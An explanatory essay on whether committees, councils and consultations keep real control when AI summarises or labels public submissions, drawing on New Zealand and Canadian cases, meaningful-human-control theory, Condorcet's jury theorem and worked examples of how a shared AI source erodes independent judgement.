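# Human control in group decisions when AI prepares the information

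## Group decisions on information prepared by AI

Committees, citizens' assemblies, government teams and online crowds now often decide on material they have not read in full, because an artificial intelligence (AI) system has first sorted it, condensed it or passed it on to them. Between November 2024 and January 2025, for example, New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation consulted the public on a proposed law, the Regulatory Standards Bill, and received 22,821 submissions. A consultancy called Public Voice used a large language model (an AI program that processes and produces text) to label each submission as for the bill, partly for it, against it or unclear. Ministry staff read 939 submissions by hand, mostly long ones and those from organisations, to identify the arguments. The ministry's 44-page summary, *Regulatory Standards Bill* (2025), reports 20,108 submissions against the bill, 76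 wholly or partly in favour and 2,637 with no clear position. The summary went to Cabinet with the policy paper.

Ministry staff had checked a sample of the model's labels against their own, but for most of the 22,821, Cabinet's figures used the model's label. Such cases raise the question of whether the people making the decision still exercise their own judgement.

### Crowds that count and groups that talk

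Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to judge or solve problems better than its members do alone. Groups do not always have it, and *Crowdsourcing in medical research* limits the idea to certain settings. The term covers two procedures. In the first, usually called the wisdom of crowds, members judge separately, without needing to meet, and someone averages their guesses or counts their votes. In the second, members reach an answer through discussion. *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* (Cui and Yasseri, 2024) makes this distinction but uses "collective intelligence" for both. The broad sense suits committees, which mostly discuss first and then vote.

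*Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between combining people's guesses and letting them talk. In its example, four people guess the height of the Eiffel Tower at 100, 200, 500 and 800 metres. A procedure that combines the guesses can use only those four numbers. The plain average is 400 metres, and dropping the two extremes gives 350, which is 26 metres off. A group that talks can set the guesses aside. Its members might agree that the tower looks about as tall as a 100-storey building, allow 3.5 metres a storey, and reach 350 metres by a calculation that none of them had made beforehand.

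Counting votes corrects errors by letting them cancel out. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic result in 1785. If each of 101 voters has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and they judge independently, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If each has a 40 per cent chance, the majority is right about 2 per cent of the time. Discussion corrects errors by letting members point out each other's mistakes. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* describes a trade-off in which voting may preserve mistakes that discussion would have caught, while discussion may lead a group to follow a charismatic leader to an illusory consensus.

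### What the AI does before the group sees the material

Pre-processing is anything an AI does to information before the group sees it, such as summarising it. Large language models now do most pre-processing.

The software first splits the instruction and the submissions into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model uses the whole string of tokens to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the string, and repeats the calculation until the summary ends. The probabilities depend on billions of numerical weights, which the developer adjusted in training, first to make the model predict existing text well and later to make its answers earn high ratings. The summary is new text, even where it resembles the submissions. The basic procedure does not count how many people made a point or compare finished sentences with the originals.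 Current models can write working notes or run a small program that does the counting, but someone has to set them up to do it. When the material is too long for one pass, a common method is to summarise it in batches and then summarise the summaries, so a point must be included in at least two rounds of summaries to reach the reader.

Labelling works the same way, except that the model produces only one term from a fixed list, such as "oppose". Ordinary software then counts the labels.

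Pre-processing takes several forms, and a single system may combine them:

- Filtering removes material. The New Zealand ministry used AI, among other tools, to pick out possible duplicates and submissions on unrelated subjects, which staff then confirmed by hand.
- Sorting puts each item under a theme. The UK Department for Transport has a tool that assigns a theme to a response when most of several models agree on it, as Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* explains.
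- Summarising replaces many texts with a short one. Nelson City Council, also in New Zealand, had an AI tool summarise the views in 1,505 submissions on its long-term plan, and staff used the result for the first draft of their report to councillors, according to RNZ's *How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions* (2025).
- Ranking sets the order in which people meet the material. A forum might show its members the twenty comments that a model scores as most constructive and leave the other thousand further down the page.
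- Recommending singles something out. A hiring panel might receive six applications with the model's preferred candidate marked.
- Relaying carries points between groups, as when an AI agent brings an argument from one chat room into another.
- Facilitating happens while the group is at work. An AI mediator can, for instance, draft a common statement from the opinions that participants have written down, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) considers the case of one that combines 1,000 of them.

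Each form depends on parameters that somebody chose beforehand, which determine how the AI prepares the information. They include the model, the prompt (the written instruction), the sources, the categories, the length and the rules for what to leave out. In a pilot project that the planning researcher Xinyu Fu organised with Hamilton City Council, the prompt listed five things for ChatGPT to extract from each piece of public feedback: the submitter's stance, the reasons, the decision sought, the sentiment and the planning topics. A remark that fitted none of the five had no place in the output. Fu told RNZ that even a slight change in the wording of a prompt may change the responses.

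The operator is the person or body that sets the parameters. In the Regulatory Standards Bill consultation, the ministry and Public Voice shared this role. The ministry wrote the logic for telling support from opposition, and Public Voice applied it to the model. Staff labelled a sample themselves, and the two bodies then refined the model until its labels closely matched the staff's. Cabinet received the results of this analysis.

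Operators differ in how much they disclose. Canada's innovation department, ISED, consulted the public on a national AI strategy in October 2025 and collected more than 64,600 responses. ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) names the four language models that processed them: Cohere's Command A, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Google's Gemini Flash. *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, an article on the technology news site BetaKit, notes that the department did not publish its prompts or workflow. ISED did disclose a target success rate of at least 90 per cent for categorising responses, but did not explain how it judged success. That target would allow about 6,500 of the 64,600 responses to be miscategorised.

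### The argument for human control

The usual defence of these arrangements is that people still make the decision. Spelled out, it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A group that pools independent judgements corrects mistakes, the AI's included.
2. Preparation by AI leaves the substance of the evidence intact.
3. Whoever discusses and votes last decides.

Therefore the group stays in control of the decision.

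The premises are that the group receives all the evidence, that its members weigh it and catch any errors, and that their vote decides the matter. These premises support one another, because a few errors in a summary do little harm if the members notice them.

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the volume of submissions. New Zealand's Treaty Principles Bill drew more than 300,000. At one minute each, reading them would take 5,000 hours, or well over two years of full-time work. David Wilson, the Clerk of the House of Representatives, told RNZ that people understand no individual MP could do it. RNZ (2025) reported that the Select Committee Office had about 35 people, who would normally have dealt with around 200,000 submissions over three years. Eddie Clark, a lecturer in public law, objects that staff did read more than 100,000 submissions on a single bill in 2021, and that the problem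 is a lack of money and time. His objection is fair for 100,000 submissions but weaker for three times as many, with several large consultations running at once.

For many groups, the realistic alternative to an AI summary is to read only a sample of the submissions, or none of them. Beth Simone Noveck, who is otherwise wary of automated synthesis, writes in *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published by Reboot Democracy, that AI can translate, classify, cluster and summarise in hours what used to take teams days or weeks. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a guide for policymakers, likewise puts first the ability to search more text than a team could read. On this view, pre-processing adds to a group's control, because a committee is better placed to judge when it knows something about every submission than when it knows a great deal about only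 the top fifty.

Experiments support the first premise. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards (say A, K, 4 and 7) and are given the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. They must choose exactly the cards that could show the rule to be false, which are the A and the 7. Around 10 per cent of people succeed alone. When groups can exchange reasons, the figure rises to about 70 per cent, according to *Due deference to denialism*, which connects the gain with people's tendency to examine claims they want to reject far more carefully than claims they want to accept. This bias is a weakness in someone reasoning alone, but in a group somebody usually wants to reject a wrong answer and so examines it carefully.

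Discussion brings a similar gain in estimation. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues put 500 people into 125 chat rooms of four and asked them to agree on answers to general-knowledge questions. The agreed answers had an average error of 0.72 on the study's normalised scale, compared with 1.18 for the averages of the same members' earlier guesses. The average of eight agreed answers was also more accurate than the average of 32 individual ones. This supports the finding of *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (2017) that a few small discussions can produce better estimates than a large crowd of people guessing separately.

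Those groups had no AI to correct. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the premise. Human judges chose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology, then chose again after reading a debate in which two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides. Although half of what they read argued for the false statement, their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Where several judges settled the answer by weighted vote, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. However, the judges needed to hear both sides. When a single copy of the model argued for one answer, accuracy did not change reliably (51.3 per cent before, 48.8 per cent after).

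To support the second premise, that AI leaves the substance intact, defenders can first cite what operators say about their own checks. The standard is demanding. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) calls for summaries that are informative and neutral and represent the full range of views, including those of minorities. The operators believe they meet it. After comparing the model's counts with its staff's own reading, the Ministry for Regulation (2025) said in a reply to an official information request that it was "confident that this analysis captured the full range of views". ISED had human reviewers validate and refine the AI's analyses and described the outcome as "thorough, unbiased reporting".

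A more general defence of using AI to prepare information is that human readers tire, get bored and have favourites, whereas a well-instructed model is consistent, as Fu told RNZ, and can document its steps so that someone else can repeat them. Ministers and committees have also long worked from officials' digests, and few people would conclude that the officials were governing. If a Cabinet kept control when a civil servant chose what went into the briefing, defenders ask why it should lose control when a model does the same job under the civil servant's instructions.

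The third premise rests on formal power. The model has no vote, and after it has finished, the members can still reject its summary, call for the originals, question the staff who ran it or decide the other way. The defender can accept that automation bias exists, meaning that people tend to use a machine's output instead of searching for and weighing evidence themselves, and still claim that members who give in to it had the means to do otherwise. Responsibility is also easier to assign, since voters can remove a councillor. The organisational researcher Anita Williams Woolley describes the ideal division of labour in Carnegie Mellon University's *Framework Grounded in Collective Intelligence Aims to Create Effective Collaboration*, where AI expands what people can notice, remember and reason through, and people supply "context, judgment, and accountability".

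Each select committee in New Zealand's Parliament also has the power to decide whether to use AI on submissions. Nelson's councillors had a more direct safeguard. Nicky McDonald, the council manager in charge of the process, told RNZ that staff and elected members had read every submission the tool summarised.

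## What it means for a group to stay in control

The defence of AI-prepared decisions concludes that the group stays in control, but "control" can mean several things. Suppose a town council has to decide whether to close its high street to cars. Residents have sent in 2,000 letters, and the councillors have read an AI's summary of them. They could be in control in any of four senses:

- The last word: nothing happens until the councillors vote, and they are free to vote against anything the summary suggests.
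- Correction: when the summary is wrong, for instance because it puts most shopkeepers in favour of the closure when most are against, the councillors still reach the right answer.
- Responsiveness: the decision depends on what residents wrote and on other facts about the street, and would not change merely because the operator had picked a different model, prompt or length.
- Power over the AI: the councillors can order different settings or stop using the AI altogether.

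A council can have the final vote and still be unable to notice a mistake. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, divides the overseer's job into monitoring, which means knowing what the system is doing and what could go wrong, and intervention, which means having the opportunity, skill and resources to stop, override or modify it. Correcting a mistake takes both, because a council that cannot monitor the AI will not know when to use its power to intervene.

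A group's control depends as much on its resources as on its rules. If each submission took a minute to read, ten officials could read all those on New Zealand's Regulatory Standards Bill in about a week, but they would need about three months for those on the Treaty Principles Bill. A committee with the same right to do without the AI in both cases would find that right much harder to use for the second bill.

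### Tracking and tracing

An influential account of control over automated systems comes from the debate about weapons. By the mid-2010s many governments agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over weapons that select their own targets, but policymakers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence in the process is not enough, since that person may only press a button whenever a light comes on. They start from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, in which people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. From this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, tracking and tracing.

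Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief tracks the facts only if it would have been different had the facts been different. Suppose a viewer sees Federer serving for the match in the Wimbledon final, switches off and concludes that he has won. In fact, rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play then resumes and he wins this year's final too. The viewer's belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but it doesn't track the facts, because she would have believed the same thing if he had lost.

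Machines can fail in the same way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Responsiveness is tracking applied to a group's decision, which can depend on the wording of a prompt just as the classifier's output depended on snow. Correction is partial evidence of tracking, because a council that overturns a wrong summary is responding to something the AI missed.

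Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also recognise that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. In the paper's example of how this can fail, the programmers know a weapon's limits but leave the moral decisions to the commanders, who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The council could fail in the same way if an analyst knows that the model misreads sarcastic letters but assumes the councillors will allow for it, while the councillors answer for the vote but assume the summary is complete. Tracing matters most for power over the AI, because a council can use that power sensibly only if someone who answers for the result also knows what the settings do.

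A group is in control of an AI system only if the system tracks the group's own reasons. On this account, the reasons of designers, legislators or policymakers can also satisfy tracking, so a summary could be under meaningful human control without being under the council's control. If officials who want the street closed write the prompt to suit themselves, the AI still tracks human reasons, but they are the officials' reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that fails tracing to a manipulated person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than their own. The comparison also fits this council, even though the officials understand exactly what they are doing.

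A system can also follow an immediate instruction and miss its purpose. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with many steps, can track near-term reasons perfectly while failing to track deeper ones. For example, an AI might correctly count supporters and opponents of the closure but not report who could no longer reach the doctor, which was the council's main reason for consulting people.

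*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) offers a precedent for applying the two conditions to information instead of weapons. It adapts them to research, where tracing means understanding how a scientific item, such as a model, behaves by the standards of the discipline. A council would need a comparable standard for summaries, such as a limit on how many distinct objections a summary may omit.

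### Whether a group has a judgement of its own

If the reasons must be the group's, the group must be able to have reasons. In *Group agency*, the philosophers List and Pettit argue that some groups are agents over and above their members. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives three conditions for being an agent: it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. Companies and courts can meet these conditions, but the pedestrians who happen to be on a street do not.

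A group's judgement can differ from its members' judgements. Suppose three councillors agree to close a street only if most residents want it and the shops would keep their trade.

| | Most residents want it | Shops would keep their trade | Close the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor B | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

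Each councillor is consistent, but the three majority views contradict one another. To act as a single agent, the council needs a procedure that produces a coherent set of views. It could vote on the two conditions and let the conclusion follow, but then it would close the street even though two of its three members would vote against closing it. List cites formal results of this kind to argue that a group's view on a question cannot in general be worked out from its members' views on that question alone, by majority or any other rule.

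This matters for control because whoever prepares the material can influence the procedure. With the same letters and the same opinions among councillors, the street closes if the AI's summary divides the issue into two questions and the council votes on each, but stays open if the summary presents a single question. Responsiveness can therefore fail even when every member reasons well.

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, argue that the axioms behind List and Pettit's case neither describe nor properly constrain the judgements of groups. A reader who agrees can drop the talk of group agents and apply the four senses to the members' joint decision. The street example still works because it requires only three people and two ways of counting their votes.

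### Three imaginary committees

A committee that approves every recommendation of an AI that is always right has a perfect record and the last word on every decision. But its correction rate, the share of the AI's wrong inputs on which the group still decides correctly, cannot be calculated because there were no wrong inputs. A committee that checked each recommendation against the evidence could have the same record as one that signed them unread. The two differ in what they would have done if the AI had been wrong. *If everybody is thinking alike, somebody isn't thinking!*, a post on the consultancy blog PolymathMind, reports a similar distinction from a 2022 study of medical diagnosis by Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina. Some professionals question the AI's result and relate it to their own view, while others accept it without reflection, which the post calls closer to automation.

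The committee that signs without reading may still have some control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people can control a system without directing each of its actions. If the members tested the AI before adopting it, monitor its results and would stop using it if those got worse, they control the policy of relying on it, though not the individual decisions. If they never tested it, they lack this control, and any good results are due to luck.

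A second committee rolls a die for each recommendation and overturns the AI whenever the die shows a six. The committee regularly overrules the AI, so it is not deferring to it, but it overturns right and wrong recommendations at the same rate, one in six. Its interventions therefore do not respond to any reason for or against a recommendation. The members are still responsible for the results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must answer for the outcome and cannot blame the coin.

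The third committee lacks responsiveness. It awards a grant after reading a summary of the application, but it would have refused the same application if the prompt for the summary had asked for "main concerns" instead of "main points". The committee may well have made the right decision, and it may be good at catching false statements. That skill would not help here, because both summaries could be accurate in every sentence, and true statements alone can provably steer a voting majority.

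Such a flip does not always matter much. When the case for and against a grant is almost even, any small influence can change the vote, and little is lost either way. If the members asked for concerns because they wanted to be cautious with public money, the prompt reflects their own reasons, and their decision should depend on it. The flip is troubling when nobody on the committee chose the wording or knew that it mattered. A committee can also be unaffected by the prompt and still be unresponsive. If it refuses every grant, its decision will never flip, but no fact about an application will change it either.

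### Why agreement does not measure control

It is a mistake to judge a group's independence by how often it departs from the AI's advice, though people often do. Suppose, for example, that an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong, and two committees each overturn it 16 times.

| | Committee A | Committee B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 84% | 84% |
| Wrong answers overturned | 16 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
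| Right answers overturned | 0 of 80 | 13 of 80 |
| Correction rate | 80% | 15% |
| Correct decisions | 96 | 70 |

Committee B would have made 80 correct decisions if it had never overturned the AI. It actually did about as well as the committee with the die would have done. If 16 overturns were spread at random over the 100 cases, they would fall, on average, on 3.2 wrong answers and 12.8 right ones.

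The correction rate also needs to be read alongside the share of right answers that the committee overturned. A committee that reversed all 100 answers would have a correction rate of 100 per cent but only 20 correct decisions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring as signal detection, the task of telling a real warning sign from noise, where false alarms count as well as hits. Committee A overturned 80 per cent of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. Committee B overturned 15 per cent of the wrong answers and 16 per cent of the right ones, so it showed no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

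*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of people taking advice from AI. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing its advice. The review points out that neither measure shows whether people were right to do so. It adopts a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct from incorrect advice and act on the difference. Twenty of the studies asked people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. Without that initial answer, researchers can't tell whether someone who followed good advice learned from it or would have given the same answer anyway.

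In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people, each working alone and not in a group, to judge whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. Three independent car experts had determined the right answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that the advice was correct 75 per cent of the time. Participants overturned the advice in 30.5 per cent of cases, rejecting correct advice in 20.8 per cent of all cases and wrong advice in 9.7 per cent. They therefore overturned about 39 per cent of the wrong advice (the correction rate) and about 28 per cent of the correct advice. They were better than chance at telling the two apart, but made only 64 per cent of their decisions correctly, against the 75 per cent they would have achieved by always agreeing.

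Their results also show that accuracy is a poor measure of control. Some participants saw only the AI's verdict, while others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, each with an explanation. Participants who saw the fuller display made more correct decisions (66.9 per cent against 61.8) but had a lower correction rate (35.4 per cent against 43.8). The differences in correction rate across all four versions of the display were small enough to be due to chance, so it is safe to conclude only that fuller information did not help people catch errors. Those who saw the fuller display made more correct decisions mainly because they agreed more often with advice that was usually right.

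An auditor can measure a correction rate only on questions with a known right answer, and whether to close a street may not have one. The auditor can still check factual steps in the decision, such as whether most of the shopkeepers who wrote in oppose the closure, and count how often the council gets them right when the summary has them wrong.

### The comparison with clerks and briefings

Committees have long relied on officials' digests, and this also suggests an objection to the four senses themselves. A clerk decides which letters to quote and in what order, and a council might well have voted differently after a differently worded briefing. If the four senses are applied strictly, it may follow that few committees ever controlled much. Researchers, too, treat dependence on people and dependence on AI as comparable. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI*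 (2025) describes how studies of AI advice adopted a framework from earlier research on human advice, the judge-advisor framework, in which one person receives advice and decides what to do with it.

The objection is right that dependence alone does not remove control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider a pilot who has to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. They think this reliance is unavoidable, but that the pilot must check beforehand, or have others check, that the aircraft will let the pilot do their duty. They add that the aircraft's designers must not make such checks unduly difficult. A committee that relies on a digest has a similar duty to check it, whether a clerk or an AI system wrote it. Whether the committee can do so depends on how clerks and AI systems differ.

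An AI can process every submission when staff have time for only a sample, but it applies the same prompt to all of them. If 35 members of staff share the reading, some of their errors and biases will offset one another, whereas a category missing from the prompt will be missed in every submission. Checking the AI's results takes time from the same staff who were too few to do the reading. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the related irony that the people whose imperfections a system is meant to overcome end up overseeing it.

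A clerk usually serves one committee, or a few, while thousands of groups can use the same AI model in the same week. According to PolymathMind, the consultancy McKinsey announced in early 2026 that it had 25,000 AI agents alongside 40,000 people, with many of the agents retrieving documents and summarising reports as junior consultants used to. Shared systems were dangerous before AI. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the faulty accounting system that led to the UK Post Office's wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. Officials accepted the system's figures despite substantial evidence that they were wrong, and chose to believe that hundreds of postmasters were thieves. One dishonest or careless bookkeeper could hardly have done that much damage. Committees that might have exposed one another's mistakes can now all receive the same mistake,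 which is the most serious point against AI in the comparison with a clerk.

A clerk and an AI can both answer questions. The AI can do so at any hour and at any length, and if it has access to the letters, it can find the passage behind a sentence faster than a clerk could. But a clerk can remember setting a letter aside and explain why, or warn the chair unprompted that something felt wrong. When someone asks a language model why it left a letter out, it generates new text, which may not describe what happened in the earlier run. People also invent reasons after the fact, so the difference is one of degree.

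It is more useful to ask an AI where the evidence is than to ask it to justify its advice. In the used-car experiment, explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, but barely changed the correction rate (40.0 per cent without explanations, 37.7 with). *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. These are correlations, and sceptical people may simply look at the evidence more. Still, a council that asks to see the letters is better placed to find an error than one that asks the AI for a justification.

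A clerk is easier to hold accountable than an AI. A council can discipline a clerk who slants a briefing, and the clerk knows it. With an AI, the responsibility has to fall on people, and List names those who knowingly operate the system, those who authorise its use and those who design it. He also argues that it is fair to hold an agent responsible only if it can make moral judgements, has or can reasonably get the information it needs, and controls its choice. Councillors who receive a slanted summary through no fault of their own therefore have a partial excuse. If the operator can say that the councillors had the last word, and the councillors can say that they trusted the operator, each can blame the other. List warns that nobody should escape blame because "the algorithm did it". He is writing about systems that act on their own, but people can make the same excuse when an AI only writes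 the summary.

The AI's greatest advantage is that people can rerun its work. An operator who has kept the prompt, the sources and the model can repeat a summary, or change only one setting as a practical check on responsiveness. Nobody can rerun a clerk's work this way, because the clerk would remember the letters. Mishra and colleagues questioned GPT-5.1 separately about each car's photographs, its specifications and the two together, so they could see what answers it gave from each kind of evidence alone. A human appraiser who had already seen the photographs could not have set them aside when judging the specifications. List describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", which would record a robot's inputs and internal states as a flight recorder does, so that investigators could reconstruct its decisions.

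This advantage exists only if the operator keeps the records and lets others use them. Canada's innovation department, for instance, withheld its prompts and workflow, so outsiders could not repeat its analysis. The results of such reruns also need to be presented carefully. When Mishra and colleagues showed participants the AI's separate verdicts on the cars' photographs and specifications, the share of wrong advice they overturned fell from 41.9 to 35.8 per cent. Participants trusted the AI more when the two verdicts agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. When the verdicts conflicted, participants decided much as they would have without seeing them.

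## Independent judgement and the effect of a shared AI source

The first premise of the defence is that groups correct the AI's mistakes, which assumes that group members judge independently. A majority can be far more reliable than its individual members when their errors are independent, but members who have all read the same AI's output may make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's theorem

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two answers, one of them correct. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) sets out its conditions. Every member votes for one of the two answers. All members are equally likely to be right, and more likely to be right than wrong. They also vote independently, so one member's mistake doesn't change the probability that another member is wrong. Under these conditions, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one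 (counting only odd-sized groups, to avoid ties), and the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows.

*Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Shteingart, Marom and colleagues, 2020) gives a short proof of why adding members can make a majority vote more accurate. Two members added to an odd-sized group can change the result only if it was decided by one vote. In that case, they overturn a right decision if they are both wrong, and correct a wrong decision if they are both right. When each member is right 70 per cent of the time, they correct seven wrong decisions for every three right ones they overturn. The majority is then right 78 per cent of the time in groups of three, 84 per cent in groups of five and 90 per cent in groups of nine.

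When members are more often wrong than right, voting overturns correct individual judgements more often than it corrects mistaken ones. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) therefore treats a one-half chance of each member being right as the threshold below which voting amplifies error.

When members of a group judge independently, the majority is wrong only if enough of them happen to make a mistake on the same question. In a group of nine whose members are each right 70 per cent of the time, this happens on about 10 per cent of questions. A shared source of error can mislead five members at once. Independence also matters for estimates. If some members of a committee put the cost of a bridge too high and others too low, averaging removes much of the error, but it can't correct the figure if they all took it from a report that omitted the approach roads.

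### Nine members and one AI

Suppose this committee of nine starts using an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time. On each question, each member has a 50 per cent chance of adopting the AI's answer, independently of the others, and otherwise uses their own judgement as before. On a typical question, four or five of the nine are therefore following the AI.

If each member of a group is right 70 per cent of the time alone, and follows an AI's answer half the time, an AI that is right 80 per cent of the time makes every member more accurate. When the AI is right, a member is right 85 per cent of the time, because they follow it in 50 per cent of cases and judge correctly in 70 per cent of the rest. When the AI is wrong, a member is right only if they use their own judgement and it is sound, which happens 35 per cent of the time. Overall, each member is right 0.8 × 85 + 0.2 × 35 = 75 per cent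 of the time.

The majority, however, becomes less accurate. It is right 99.4 per cent of the time when the AI is right, but only 17.2 per cent of the time when the AI is wrong, because nearly six of the nine members are then wrong on average. Since the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the majority is right 0.8 × 99.4 + 0.2 × 17.2 = 83 per cent of the time overall, down from 90. If the nine members were each right 75 per cent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 95 per cent of the time.

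The 17 per cent is the committee's correction rate, the share of the AI's wrong answers that it corrects. Without the AI's influence, the members would have got about 90 per cent of those questions right, if they are no harder for people than the rest.

If the AI is right with probability *a*, the majority does as well as it did alone when 99.4*a* + 17.2(1 − *a*) = 90.1, which gives *a* = 0.887. The AI would therefore have to be right more than about 89 per cent of the time to improve the decisions of this committee, whose members are each right 70 per cent of the time on their own.

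| | No AI | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 89% | AI right 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each member right | 70% | 75% | 79% | 82.5% |
| Majority right | 90% | 83% | 90% | 95% |
| Correction rate | 90% | 17% | 17% | 17% |

The last column shows a problem with judging control by results. With an AI that is right 95 per cent of the time, the committee is right 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.1 per cent without the AI. Yet its correction rate is still 17 per cent, because that rate depends on what members do when the AI is wrong, not on how often it is wrong. Nearly nine in ten of the committee's remaining mistakes come from the AI, and the nine members improve on the AI's own accuracy by 0.3 of a percentage point.

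They are also vulnerable if the AI is less accurate on some subject than its record suggests. On questions where it is right only 60 per cent of the time, the majority would be right 67 per cent of the time, slightly less often than one member working alone.

The correction rate follows from applying Condorcet's theorem to only the questions that the AI gets wrong. Voting makes correction more likely if members are right more than half the time on those questions, and less likely if they are right less than half the time. A member who is right 70 per cent of the time alone, and follows the AI on a share *s* of occasions, is right on 0.7 × (1 − *s*) of the AI's errors. This falls below one half once *s* passes two-sevenths, or about 29 per cent. Karge gives the general form of this limit for what voting theorists call an opinion leader, an outside source that voters sometimes copy.

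Past that limit, enlarging the committee does not protect against the AI's errors. If 101 such members each followed the 80-per-cent AI half the time, they would correct about one in a thousand of its errors and be right 80 per cent of the time, about as often as the AI. On their own, they would have been right almost every time. Aksu likewise finds that when a shared cause of error can push each voter's chance of being right below one half, adding voters cannot reduce the group's error rate below a certain minimum.

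The example may understate the AI's benefit in some respects. It assumes that members are good at the task and entirely independent. If each were right only 60 per cent of the time, their majority alone would be right 73 per cent of the time. An AI that is right 80 per cent of the time would raise that to 80, though the correction rate would fall from 73 to 10 per cent. The example also assumes that members follow the AI at random. Real people may notice some of its mistakes and follow it less when it is wrong, but experiments are needed to measure how much less.

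### How many independent voices there are

Statisticians can express the loss of independence as a number of voices. If *n* sources have errors with an average correlation of *r*, then averaging them removes as much error as averaging this many independent sources:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

The correlation *r* measures how much two sources tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if their errors rise and fall exactly together. The formula gives *n* when *r* is 0 and one when *r* is 1. The result never exceeds 1/*r*, so any number of sources with a correlation of 0.5 count as at most two independent sources.

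The formula comes from the variance of an average, the usual measure of its random error. Averaging *n* independent sources divides the variance by *n*, but correlation between the sources multiplies the result by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The formula assumes that the sources are equally accurate and equally weighted, and that every pair has the same correlation, *r*. It also leaves out any bias that pushes every source the same way on every question, which averaging does not reduce. For majority votes, the number is only a guide.

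For the committee with the 80-per-cent AI, Karge's equations give a correlation of 0.21 between any two members' votes, which makes the nine members equivalent to about 3.3 independent voices. This number describes their accuracy fairly well, since three independent people who are each right 75 per cent of the time would reach a correct majority 84 per cent of the time. However, it is a poor measure of their control. With the 95-per-cent AI, the correlation falls to 0.08 and the number of voices rises to 5.4 only because the AI makes fewer errors for members to share, and members still correct only 17 per cent of those errors.

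The evidence so far suggests that a committee would regain little independence by having its members consult different AI models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro (both from 2024) and a version of Claude Sonnet for the probability of a "yes" on 568 already settled questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlations between the models' errors were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs, with a mean of 0.77. With that mean, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 voices (Spiro reports about 1.3), so consulting all three models provides barely more than one independent opinion.

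Some of the answers may have been in the models' training data. Spiro therefore excluded the 154 questions that all three models answered correctly with near certainty, and the mean correlation on the rest was 0.78. More seriously, some of this correlation would arise between any competent forecasters. If two people independently give an event a 30 per cent chance and it happens, their errors are identical. The figure of 1.2 voices therefore reflects unpredictable events as well as shared biases. Spiro quotes a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in crowds, but that range comes from a 2014 study, not from these questions.

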